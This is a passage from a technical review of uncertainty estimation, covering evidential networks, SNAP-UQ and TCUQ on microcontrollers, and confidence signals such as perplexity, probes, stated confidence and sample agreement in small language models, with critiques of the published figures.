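| 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 | 1 | No evidence |
| 18, 1, 1 | 0.90 | 0.15 | Some evidence for one rhythm |
| 180, 10, 10 | 0.90 | 0.015 | Much evidence, mostly for one rhythm |
| 100, 100, 100 | 0.33 | 0.01 | Much evidence that the recording is ambiguous |

Softmax can't distinguish the first row from the last, or the second from the third.

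The main criticism is that the training labels don't determine how much evidence the network should report. Jia and colleagues use a common loss, which for an example with true class $y$ is

$$L = \log \alpha_0 - \log \alpha_y = -\log p_y$$

This loss depends only on the probability of the true class. The parameters (18, 1, 1) and (180, 10, 10) give the same loss for every possible label, although $u$ differs by a factor of ten. A label shows which answer was right, but not how sure the network should have been. The size of $u$ therefore depends partly on choices such as the starting weights, the length of training and any added penalty. It may still be higher for unfamiliar inputs, but developers have to test this.

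Prior networks are trained to output little evidence on unfamiliar examples. Lamaakal and colleagues consider this unrealistic for many embedded devices, because developers rarely have such examples. Posterior networks instead calculate the evidence from the density of the training data in feature space. In the TCUQ experiments, a posterior network had a negative log-likelihood of 0.29 on handwritten digits, worse than the 0.20 of ordinary softmax with temperature scaling. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the posterior network was slightly better, at 0.46 compared with 0.49 for softmax.

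### SNAP-UQ

Lamaakal and colleagues presented SNAP-UQ at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It looks for unusual activations, the values that a layer passes on, in the middle of the network as well as near the end. Corruption such as blur can disturb these values while the softmax confidence stays high. In most of the experiments, the method monitors two layers. For each one, the device does the following:

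1. Compress the previous layer's activations into 32 to 128 numbers.
2. Use two small linear functions of these numbers to predict a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each of the next layer's $d$ activations.
3. Let the network compute the actual activations $a_i$ as usual, and calculate the surprise:

$$e = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{a_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

If the predicted mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, an activation of 2.5 adds 1 to the sum and one of 4.0 adds 16. On familiar inputs, $e$ should be close to 1. The device averages the surprise over the monitored layers and combines it with the softmax confidence in a logistic formula that estimates the probability of a mistake. The predictors learn without labels, but fitting the logistic formula requires labelled examples, including corrupted and unfamiliar ones.

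The surprise can miss mistakes on clean but ambiguous inputs, because these may pass through the network normally. Softmax confidence can help catch these mistakes. For speech, the surprise alone had an AUROC of 0.93, and adding softmax confidence raised it to 0.94.

The tests used two boards, and the table gives storage and time per prediction.

| Board and task | Plain network | SNAP-UQ | Deep ensemble | Early-exit ensemble |
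|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, speech | 220 KB, 60 ms | 182 KB, 52 ms | 290 KB, 70 ms | 360 KB, 85 ms |
| Larger, photographs | 280 KB, 95 ms | 292 KB, 83 ms | 680 KB, 125 ms | 540 KB, 110 ms |
| Smaller, speech | 140 KB, 170 ms | 118 KB, 113 ms | 210 KB, 200 ms | 320 KB, 240 ms |
| Smaller, photographs | 180 KB, 260 ms | 158 KB, 178 ms | Did not fit | Did not fit |

These figures don't show how much SNAP-UQ adds to a network's running time and size. The network with SNAP-UQ is faster than the plain one in every row and smaller in three of the four, even though the method adds work. According to a note, SNAP-UQ ran with 8-bit numbers and merged operations, which presumably saved more than the method added. The ensemble figures are also odd. On the smaller board, the speech ensemble took only 18% longer than one network, although the paper describes ensembles of three or five networks, each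 needing its own pass.

The number of parameters is a better measure of the overhead. Each monitored layer needs about $2dr + 2d$, where $d$ is the number of activations and $r$ is the number of compressed values. With 256 activations and 64 compressed values, the parameters take up 33 KB at one byte each, excluding the compression step. Lamaakal and colleagues put the total at a few tens of kilobytes and the extra arithmetic at less than 2%. The added time is therefore negligible, but the added storage is significant on a chip with 256 KB.

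The next table shows how well each method separated correct answers from mistakes on a mixture of clean and corrupted inputs. It includes TCUQ, the stream-based method described below.

| AUROC | Digits | Speech | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| QUTE | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| TCUQ | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| SNAP-UQ | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

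SNAP-UQ has the best or joint best result for each task. For photographs, this required monitoring both layers, since with only one its AUROC was 0.83 or 0.84, no better than softmax. It also raised alarms about falling accuracy sooner than softmax, after a median of 24 inputs instead of 42 for digits and 41 instead of 67 for speech.

However, the values for softmax, the deep ensemble and QUTE all match, to two decimal places, those that Ghanathe and Wilton published. SNAP-UQ's speech test used different corruptions, including echo and changes of pitch, so new runs would be unlikely to give identical results. If the values come from the earlier paper, the speech column compares methods on different test data.

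Selective risk would be the most useful measure for deferral, but the reported figures contradict each other. For corrupted photographs, SNAP-UQ's selective risk is 12.7% at 80% coverage and 9.6% at 95%. Out of 1,000 photographs, that is about 102 accepted mistakes at 80% coverage and 91 at 95%. Lowering a confidence threshold keeps all the answers already accepted and adds more, so the number of mistakes can't fall. The figures for speech have the same problem.

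### TCUQ

TCUQ is for devices that process a continuous stream, such as a camera or microphone that is always on. The device stores its outputs for the last 16 images or 20 audio clips and compares the current output with those from one, two and four steps earlier. It calculates four signals:

- the change in the class probabilities
- the change in the features
- how often the predicted label differs from the earlier ones
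- how low the current confidence is, and how small its lead over the second most likely class

A logistic formula, fitted in advance on labelled clean and corrupted examples, combines them into a score $U_t$. The device then mixes this score with the softmax confidence $C_t$:

$$r_t = 0.7\,U_t + 0.3\,(1-C_t)$$

The method abstains if $r_t$ reaches the 90th percentile of the scores so far, unless it has already reached its abstention limit, which is 15% by default. The percentile changes with the stream and needs no labels.

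Lamaakal and colleagues call this threshold conformal, but it doesn't limit the error rate the way conformal methods with labelled calibration examples can. It mainly controls how often the device abstains. Suppose fog makes half of the network's predictions wrong. Once the percentile has adjusted, the device again abstains on about 10% of inputs. Even if all the predictions it withholds are wrong, 40 of the 90 predictions it gives per 100 inputs are still wrong, a selective risk of 44%. A fixed threshold would let the device abstain more often as conditions got worse.

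The streams in the experiments also differ from real ones because they consist of separate photographs or spoken words from standard datasets, whereas neighbouring frames of a video usually show the same scene. If ten equally common classes appear in random order, the correct label changes at 90% of steps, so a changing label doesn't indicate a problem. Removing the time-based signals lowered the score for detecting drops in accuracy on photographs from 0.54 to 0.46, but their benefit on real video could be quite different.

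The larger board was an STM32F767ZI, and the smaller one was an STM32L432KC, which had the same amount of memory as Ghanathe and Wilton's smaller board. TCUQ added 5 to 13 KB to the plain network's storage and 1 to 9 ms to its running time across both boards and the speech and photograph tasks. It also needed about 3 KB more working memory on the larger board. For speech on the smaller board, TCUQ took 169 ms, while the deep ensemble took 296 ms and the early-exit ensemble took 352 ms.

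For photographs, neither ensemble fit in the smaller board's memory, so TCUQ could be compared there only with the plain network. TCUQ is a practical option in that case, but its advantage over an ensemble on the same chip is unknown. The ensembles' AUROC values come from runs without that memory limit.

The hardware figures need an independent check. On the smaller board, TCUQ's reported sizes are 93 KB for speech and 201 KB for photographs, and its reported time for photographs is 298 ms. Ghanathe and Wilton reported the same three figures for QUTE. QUTE adds output heads, whereas TCUQ adds a store of past outputs, so the two methods would be very unlikely to produce identical figures by chance.

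### An evidential network in three stages

Jia and colleagues describe a fuller version of UR2M, the microcontroller system mentioned earlier. It detects events such as chewing, spoken keywords or abnormal heartbeats. The network has a shallow, a medium and a deep stage, all on the same chip. After each stage, a small head for each event outputs evidence $\alpha$ for the event and $\beta$ against it. The uncertainty is

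$$u = \frac{2}{\alpha+\beta}$$

If $u$ is at or below a threshold, the device uses the answer and stops. Otherwise it runs the next stage. All events share the three stages, so adding an event requires only new heads.

The criticism of evidential networks applies to this design. Multiplying a head's final weights and biases by ten multiplies $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by ten. The predicted probability and the training loss stay the same, but $u$ falls to a tenth, so more inputs stop early although the network is no more accurate. The published description also allows division by zero, because the activation function turns negative outputs into zero and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can therefore both be zero. Adding 1 to each would prevent this and keep $u$ between 0 and 1.

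The main comparison was with an ensemble of five networks. Jia and colleagues report their lowest times and energy use for the three-stage network.

| Board | Method | Working memory | Storage | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM32F446ZE | Five-network ensemble | 75 KB | 280 KB | 717 ms | 116 mJ |
| STM32F446ZE | Three-stage network | 49 KB | 142 KB | 83 ms | 13.9 mJ |
| STM32H747XI | Five-network ensemble | 75 KB | 283 KB | 171 ms | 39.4 mJ |
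| STM32H747XI | Three-stage network | 51 KB | 145 KB | 20 ms | 4.6 mJ |

The network was fastest at the most lenient threshold, where inputs stop after the shallow stage. Without early stopping, it was still about 4.6 times as fast as the baselines that make several predictions. Most of the speed-up therefore comes from making one prediction instead of five, and early stopping multiplies it by about 1.9. The loss of accuracy from stopping early depends on the task. For heartbeats, the shallow stage was only 1 percentage point less accurate than the deep stage, but for sounds recorded in the ear, even the medium stage was 4 points less accurate than the deep one.

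The evidential outputs need very little extra memory. Another baseline stored one ordinary network and ran it on five slightly altered copies of each input. This baseline used 48 KB of working memory on the STM32F446ZE, and the three-stage network used 49 KB.

The ensemble fit on both boards, so this comparison has no missing results. Whether a model fits also depends on the size of the software library, which Jia and colleagues cut from 122 KB to 32 KB by removing unused code. A similar saving might have made room for Ghanathe and Wilton's ensemble for photographs, which narrowly failed to fit on their smaller board.

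As in the UR2M study, Jia and colleagues report Brier score, negative log-likelihood and ECE, but no AUROC for detecting mistakes. Their network was about as good as the ensemble on Brier score and negative log-likelihood. On altered inputs, its negative log-likelihood was up to 22% lower than the baseline's.

### Is it worth more than temperature scaling?

Softmax confidence with temperature scaling takes little compute, yet it is hard to beat by much on familiar inputs. In the SNAP-UQ experiments, temperature scaling lowered the negative log-likelihood for speech from 0.306 to 0.228, and SNAP-UQ reached 0.197. For digits, temperature scaling lowered it from 0.285 to 0.242, and SNAP-UQ reached 0.202. However, temperature scaling reached 0.203 for digits in the TCUQ experiments, which would leave SNAP-UQ with almost no advantage there.

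The extra machinery helps more when inputs change. Lamaakal and colleagues compared TCUQ with temperature-scaled softmax at detecting drops in accuracy, using the area under the precision–recall curve:

| Test | Softmax with temperature scaling | TCUQ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Speech | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Photographs, mildest corruption | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Photographs, strongest corruption | 0.61 | 0.77 |

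TCUQ's monitoring may not account for the whole gain, because the method also trains the network with extra exits, which developers remove before deployment. The monitor doesn't change the network's answers, so it can't have caused the F1 score on clean photographs to rise from 0.83 to 0.86.

Temperature scaling barely changes the ranking of inputs, so the AUROC of ordinary softmax is a good stand-in for that of the scaled version when deferring individual inputs. If the published values are comparable, SNAP-UQ reduces the share of pairs in which a mistake ranks above a correct answer from 25% to 10% for digits, from 10% to 6% for speech and from 16% to 13% for photographs. The improvement on digits could justify using a few tens of kilobytes, but the case for photographs is much weaker. There is no such comparison for the evidential network because Jia and colleagues did not test temperature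 scaling.

The single-pass methods also had an advantage in the data they used. SNAP-UQ and TCUQ fitted their logistic formulas to both clean and corrupted examples, while the temperature was fitted to clean examples only. Developers who have labelled corrupted examples can use them to fit Platt scaling to the softmax confidence and choose a threshold, without using more memory or computation on the device. They could also use the spare storage for a slightly larger ordinary network, which might get more answers right, though none of the three papers tests this.

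## Experiments with confidence signals in small language models

A heart-rhythm classifier outputs one of a fixed list of labels, so its softmax assigns a probability to each possible answer. A small language model on a phone generates free text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, softmax assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, but none of these is the probability that the finished answer is correct.

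One difficulty is that different wordings can have the same meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses the capital of France as an example. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over the three wordings is 1.36 bits, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Combining the two correct wordings into one answer with a probability of 0.9 reduces the entropy to 0.47 bits, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing.

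Length causes a similar problem, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.95, an answer of three tokens has a probability of 0.86 and one of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.36, even if the extra words add no errors.

### How the signals work and what they cost

The simplest signal uses the token probabilities that the model calculates anyway. For a multiple-choice question, this can be the probability of the chosen letter. For free text with $N$ tokens, developers can take the average probability or use perplexity, whose inverse serves as the confidence:

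$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right), \qquad c = \frac{1}{\text{perplexity}}$$

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.30, the average is 0.81 and the perplexity-based confidence is 0.73. Both scores are the same whether the unlikely token is a year that the model doesn't know or just the first word of a sentence that could have started in several ways.

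A model can also check its own answer. The device feeds the question and the answer back in, asks whether the answer is true, and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

$$c = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True})+P(\text{False})}$$

Asking a model whether its answer is correct takes one more pass over the text. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) tested asking the model in advance whether it can answer the question. With three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this took 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, while writing the answer and averaging its token probabilities took 1.5 to 4.8 seconds. A device could therefore defer to a larger model without writing an answer first.

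Stated confidence is a number, such as "90%", that the model writes with its answer or in a second reply. It needs only a few extra tokens and works in any app that can read the model's text.

To measure agreement among samples, the device generates several answers with some randomness and compares them. One measure that takes little compute is Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that two answers share divided by the number of different words across the two. It can score answers that disagree higher than answers that agree. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" score 0.5, while "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Rome" score 0.6.

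Semantic entropy compares meanings instead:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. Kuhn and colleagues use a second language model to check whether each of two answers implies the other.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group and calculate the entropy over the groups. If the software doesn't provide probabilities, the share of samples in each group can replace them.

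Five samples that all agree have an entropy of zero, and five that split into groups of two, one, one and one have an entropy of 1.92 bits. Kuhn and colleagues use a second model with 1.5 billion parameters to check whether answers agree. They consider the added computation small because they tested answering models with up to 30 billion parameters. On a phone with a 1-billion-parameter model, the checker would be larger than the answering model. Multiple-choice questions don't need a checker because the device can compare the answer letters.

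A probe reads the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, run a model on labelled questions, record the hidden state $h$ for each, mark each answer as right or wrong, and fit

$$c = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

If the hidden state has 2,048 values, this probe has 2,049 parameters, a negligible addition to a billion-parameter model. It can run before the model generates any text.

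| Signal | Extra work on the device | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability or perplexity | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| Probability of "True" | One more pass over question and answer | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens | Text only |
| Agreement among five samples | Four or five more answers | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | Four or five more answers, plus comparisons of meaning | Text and, for free text, usually a second model |
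| Probe | Almost none | Hidden states and labelled questions |

### Eight signals on 14 datasets

Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Confident or Seek Stronger*, compared eight confidence signals on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models, all from 2024, came from Meta, Microsoft, H2O.ai, Mistral AI, Alibaba and IBM. Eight of the 14 datasets were multiple choice, one had yes-or-no questions and five required free-text answers. The datasets covered arithmetic, common sense, general knowledge and conversations about a passage.

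The signals were average token probability, perplexity, the probability the model assigned to "True", two versions of stated confidence, word overlap among five samples, and two probes, both small four-layer networks. One probe learned from training questions in the same dataset as the test questions, and the other learned from the remaining 13 datasets.

The two probes and perplexity were consistently the three best signals. Both versions of stated confidence ranked answers poorly, even though Chuang and colleagues left out questions where the model gave no number. The probability of "True" was unpredictable. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, it worked well on a set of arithmetic problems but failed on a set of common-sense questions. Perplexity needs no labelled examples, which makes it more practical than the probes for many developers.

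Chuang and colleagues also plotted routing curves, which show overall accuracy against the share of questions sent to a larger model, either Llama 3.1 70B or GPT-4o mini. They sent the questions with the lowest confidence scores first. Deferring at random gives a straight line between the two models' accuracies, so a useful signal should give a curve above that line. The probes and perplexity again did best. Routing by stated confidence sent the larger model many questions the small models had already answered correctly.

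Nguyen's results give points on such a curve, averaged over three small models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each. The confidence signal is average token log-probability. The last column gives the values for random deferral, which form a straight line.

| Share deferred | Accuracy, least confident first | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| 20% | 45.3% | 44.4% |
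| 40% | 55.8% | 53.0% |
| 60% | 65.1% | 61.5% |
| 80% | 74.1% | 70.1% |
| 100% | 78.7% | 78.7% |

The confidence signal's AUROC was 0.65 to 0.71, depending on the model, and the gain over random deferral was at most 4 points. Most of the improvement came from using a much better model more often. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) tested routing in several languages and found that the benefit of using confidence also varies by task.

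The small models did better on the questions they were most confident about. On the 20% of questions in PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, that H2O.ai's 4-billion-parameter model was most confident about, it nearly matched GPT-4o mini. Chuang and colleagues graded both models on the same questions, so a developer can use the comparison to estimate what deferring to the larger model would add.

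### Stated confidence in eleven models

Shen, whose proofs about calibration and risk limits appeared earlier, tested stated confidence in much more detail, using eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. All ran on one MacBook Air, taking an average of 0.14 to 2.55 seconds per question. They answered school science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions from TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Shen used 200 questions from each dataset for calibration and another 1,271 from ARC-Challenge and 617 from TruthfulQA for testing, for a total of 25,168 predictions across all the models.

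In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose "A" would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options, which lowered the score of that strategy to 24.8%.

| Model | Accuracy, ARC | AUROC, ARC | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.52 | 22.4% | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.49 | 42.9% | 0.50 |
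| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.55 | 59.0% | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.58 | 69.2% | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.66 | 78.5% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.53 | 24.8% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 0.53 | 41.6% | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.54 | 50.7% | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.52 | 23.7% | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.54 | 41.2% | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.51 | 67.1% | 0.64 |

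Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both datasets. Stated confidence hardly changed with model size, so larger models were better calibrated mainly because their higher accuracy was closer to it. Below 2 billion parameters, AUROC was close to the chance level of 0.5, and the best values were only 0.63 to 0.66.

Platt scaling cut the smallest Qwen model's expected calibration error on ARC from 49.7% to 2.2%, but its AUROC stayed at 0.52. This makes the scaled model a real case of the flat model from the ten-recording example.

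Only three of the 22 combinations of model and dataset received a certificate for a 20% risk limit. In two of them, the threshold did very little:

- Qwen 14B on ARC kept 99.8% of the questions and got 8.1% of those wrong, compared with 8.2% of all questions.
- Qwen 7B on ARC kept 93.3%, and its error rate fell from 12.1% to 10.8%.
- Qwen 14B on TruthfulQA kept 43.6%, and its error rate fell from 21.5% to 14.2%.

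The first two certificates mainly show that the models were already accurate enough on ARC. Only the third depended on the model's confidence to separate good answers from bad ones.

No combination received a certificate at 10%, partly because 200 calibration questions are too few. Even with one fixed threshold that keeps all 200, a 10% certificate allows at most 12 mistakes, and a model with an error rate of 8.2% would make about 16. Chance also affects which models receive certificates. Gemma 3 12B got more ARC test questions right than Qwen 7B but received no certificate at 20%, presumably because it made more mistakes on the calibration questions.

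The smallest models can also fail to give a usable number. Llama 3.2 1B followed the requested format in only 28% of its replies, although Shen's software recovered a confidence from 72%. Rewording the prompt for three of the models didn't help much, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.58. These results are a strong case against stated confidence, but they don't rule out token probabilities or probes, which Shen didn't test.

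### Thresholds and probes on new tasks

A phone assistant gets questions that its developers never collected. Chuang and colleagues tested whether they could choose thresholds without examples from the new dataset:

1. Pool 13 of the 14 datasets and sort the questions into 30 bins by confidence.
2. Take 10% of the questions from each bin as a calibration set.
3. Find the thresholds that defer the desired shares of this set.
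4. Apply them to the dataset left out.

For both perplexity and the probe trained on other datasets, thresholds chosen without the new dataset produced routing curves that closely matched those from thresholds chosen on it. The proposed explanation is that the distribution of confidence depends mostly on the model and the signal, and very little on the questions.

This makes coverage predictable but worsens selective risk. If a model's confidence is as high on hard questions as on easy ones, a threshold keeps the same share of answers to both, but more of the answers it keeps on hard questions are wrong.

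Shen chose thresholds for a 20% risk limit on ARC and then applied them to TruthfulQA, where all five models exceeded the limit. Error rates were 21.3% for Qwen 14B, 30.8% for Qwen 7B, 32.6% for Gemma 12B and about 50% for both Llama 8B and Gemma 4B. Fitting a separate temperature for each task lowered Gemma 12B's error rate to 20.9% but cut its coverage from 99% to 35%. Llama 8B still got about half of its accepted answers wrong, and Gemma 4B had no accepted answers left.

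Results are similar for free-text answers. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) chose thresholds meant to catch a given share of wrong answers, then measured how far the actual share was from the target. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

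| Signal | Threshold from TriviaQA | From other factual questions | From arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Probability of "True" | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |
| Probe | 4.6 | 2.9 | 14.2 |

Average log-probability, which ranks answers in the same order as perplexity, held up fairly well, as did semantic entropy. But a threshold that should catch 80% of mistakes could still easily catch only 70%.

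Another weakness of probes is that their weights also depend on the training questions. Cohen and colleagues trained linear probes on 16 datasets, using models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A probe trained on one dataset often performed close to chance on another. The exceptions were mostly related datasets, such as different sets of arithmetic problems. This may explain why Chuang and colleagues had good results with a probe trained on other datasets, because its 13 training sets usually included one similar to the test set.

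Nguyen found the same weakness in a router that predicts from the question alone whether the small model will succeed. Trained on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, the router had an average AUROC of 0.66 on that dataset but only 0.55 on TriviaQA. Average log-probability, which needs no training, scored 0.68 on MMLU-Pro and 0.78 on TriviaQA, so it is the safer default when developers don't know what users will ask.

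### What repeated samples add

Some developers can't see token probabilities. Apple's on-device language model, with about 3 billion parameters, is available to other companies' apps through an interface that returns text but no internal probabilities. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, found that its stated confidence averaged 99% on factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.47. They then compared signals on free-text answers:

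| AUROC | TriviaQA | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Length of the answer | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Agreement between samples was clearly the best of these signals. When Pandey and colleagues withheld answers on which the samples disagreed too much, accuracy on factual questions rose from 43% to 83%, with 28% of the questions answered. The test had only 103 questions, so the 83% represents about 24 correct answers out of 29. By the Clopper-Pearson bound, the true error rate could still be as high as about 33%.

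Confidence estimates based on sampling depend heavily on the number of answers sampled and how they are compared. Nguyen measured word overlap between just two answers and got an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60 on MMLU-Pro, worse than token probabilities for every model.

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, argues that models with 0.36 to 1 billion parameters need repeated samples to estimate confidence because their token probabilities are useless. In 32 of 35 tests, the average entropy at each token was nearly zero and did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But one of the paper's examples casts doubt on this measurement. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters answered "D" with an entropy of 0.000 bits, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. If "D" really had a probability above 0.999, the chance of three other letters in five samples would be about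 one in 100 million. The samples probably came from different settings, or the entropy calculation was wrong. The test sets also had only 20 to 50 questions each.

Mudgal also reports that Gemma 3 1B repeatedly gave the same wrong answers, so its semantic entropy was close to zero and didn't trigger deferral. More samples wouldn't fix this. Sampling and deferral also used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer.

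### Small models that reason before answering

Many recent small models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can make token probabilities less informative. If the reasoning ends with 135, for example, the model will almost certainly copy "135" into its answer, whether or not that number is correct.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) compares models of the same size and design with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the share of correct output by 78% in relative terms but lowered AUROC by 23%. The paper measures confidence only on the final answer, so copying from the reasoning probably explains part of the decline. Expected calibration error improved, but the paper attributes this to the higher accuracy.

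Agreement among samples may suit reasoning models better than token probability does. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. For Gemma 3 4B on visual maths problems, reasoning raised the calibration error of token probability from 40% to 51% but lowered the error of agreement from 52% to 27%. Reasoning improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 comparisons, across several models and datasets. These figures don't measure how well either signal ranks correct answers above wrong ones. A phone that writes 20 tokens per second would also need more than four minutes to sample 1,000 tokens of reasoning five times.

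Training can improve stated confidence to some extent. Even after reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence, models such as Qwen3 8B tend to use only a few values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* adds supervised training before this stage, which spreads the values out. With one training method, the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.98 on mathematical tasks, but only from 0.55 to 0.64 on general reasoning. This correlation is across tasks, so a model could score well by being less confident on harder tasks, even if it can't identify its mistakes within any task.

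It is unclear whether longer reasoning makes small models more overconfident. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue that it can, based on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 47 trick questions. However, they report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every reasoning length, and that calibration error fell as low as 1.5%. These figures can't both be right, because calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

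### From multiple choice to long answers

Stated confidence did poorly on both multiple choice and free text. Shen found this with lettered options, Pandey and colleagues with short written answers, and Amit and colleagues with long outputs, where token probabilities also did better. How well the other signals work is harder to predict. Average log-probability did better on TriviaQA's written answers than on MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions, so multiple choice isn't always the easier test.

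Long answers add a problem because they can be partly right. Amit and colleagues gave more than 50 models, large and small, tasks with exactly one correct long output, such as multiplying matrices. Confidence separated right from wrong reasonably well for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, but much less well for single entries. Among the entries of one answer, AUROC was mostly between 0.45 and 0.7. The ranking of signals on these tasks agreed fairly well with the ranking on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, but only weakly with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, which is multiple-choice. A developer who picks a signal using multiple-choice questions may therefore pick the wrong one for long answers.

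For factual text, a device can split an answer into claims and check how many other sampled answers support each one. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested this on short biographies and descriptions of scientific topics in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. The best methods had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80. For one model's biographies, removing the less certain half of the claims raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%.

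Thresholds for long factual answers may also transfer between datasets better than Shen's did. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds chosen on one set of factual writing tasks kept the error rate broadly near its target on another set.

A phone would struggle to run the method that Bouchard and colleagues recommend. With ten extra samples and about 25 claims per answer, it needs eleven long answers, a language model to split the first one into claims, and 250 comparisons by another model. Five extra samples work almost as well and halve the comparisons. But Bouchard and colleagues tested only large models that run in data centres. A small model may not split its own answers reliably, and if it repeats the same false claim in every sample, the method will count the repetition as support.

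## Comparisons across model sizes

The smallest language models in the previous section had the least useful stated confidence. Their size may not be the cause, because models of different sizes usually also differ in accuracy, training data and training method. If training matters more, developers may be able to fix the problem without a larger model, but if size itself limits how well a model can detect its own errors, they have to plan around that limit.

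### How accuracy distorts the comparison

Suppose a small and a large language model both give every answer a confidence of 0.90, and the small one is right 25% of the time and the large one 70%. Their expected calibration errors are 65% and 20%, so the large model is better calibrated by this measure. But both have an AUROC of 0.5, because a confidence that is the same for every answer can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

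*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro and reports a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen3 series, which runs from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The ECE of stated confidence fell from 66% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 23% for the largest. At every size, accuracy and ECE add up to between 90% and 93%. This sum equals average confidence if a model is overconfident in every bin. Average stated confidence therefore probably stayed near 90% at all sizes, much as Shen found for other models, and calibration improved because accuracy rose towards it.

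Researchers can reduce this problem in several ways:

- They can compare models from one series with the same training recipe. Accuracy still rises with size.
- They can keep only the questions that all the models get right or all get wrong, which makes accuracy equal. This removes the questions that only the larger model can answer, where deferral would help.
- They can rescale each model's confidence on a calibration set first, which corrects constant overconfidence.
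- They can compare AUROC, which doesn't depend directly on the share of correct answers.

Even AUROC partly has this problem, because a confidence score can't separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Suppose the smallest Qwen3 model either answers a question reliably or picks one of ten options at random. Its accuracy of 24.8% would then consist of 16.4% reliable answers and 8.4% lucky guesses. A third of its correct answers would be luck, so even a confidence score that perfectly separated reliable answers from guesses would have an AUROC of only 0.83. For the largest model, with an accuracy of 69.7%, the same calculation gives a maximum of 0.98.

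### Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters

The table compares stated confidence with agreement, which is the share of ten further answers from the same model that match its first one.

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement | AUROC, stated | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 24.8% | 66.3% | 33.4% | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| 1.7 billion | 39.9% | 49.9% | 29.9% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
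| 4 billion | 52.9% | 37.0% | 25.8% | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 8 billion | 58.7% | 32.0% | 22.6% | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 14 billion | 63.2% | 26.6% | 17.8% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 32 billion | 69.7% | 22.8% | 8.2% | 0.69 | 0.82 |

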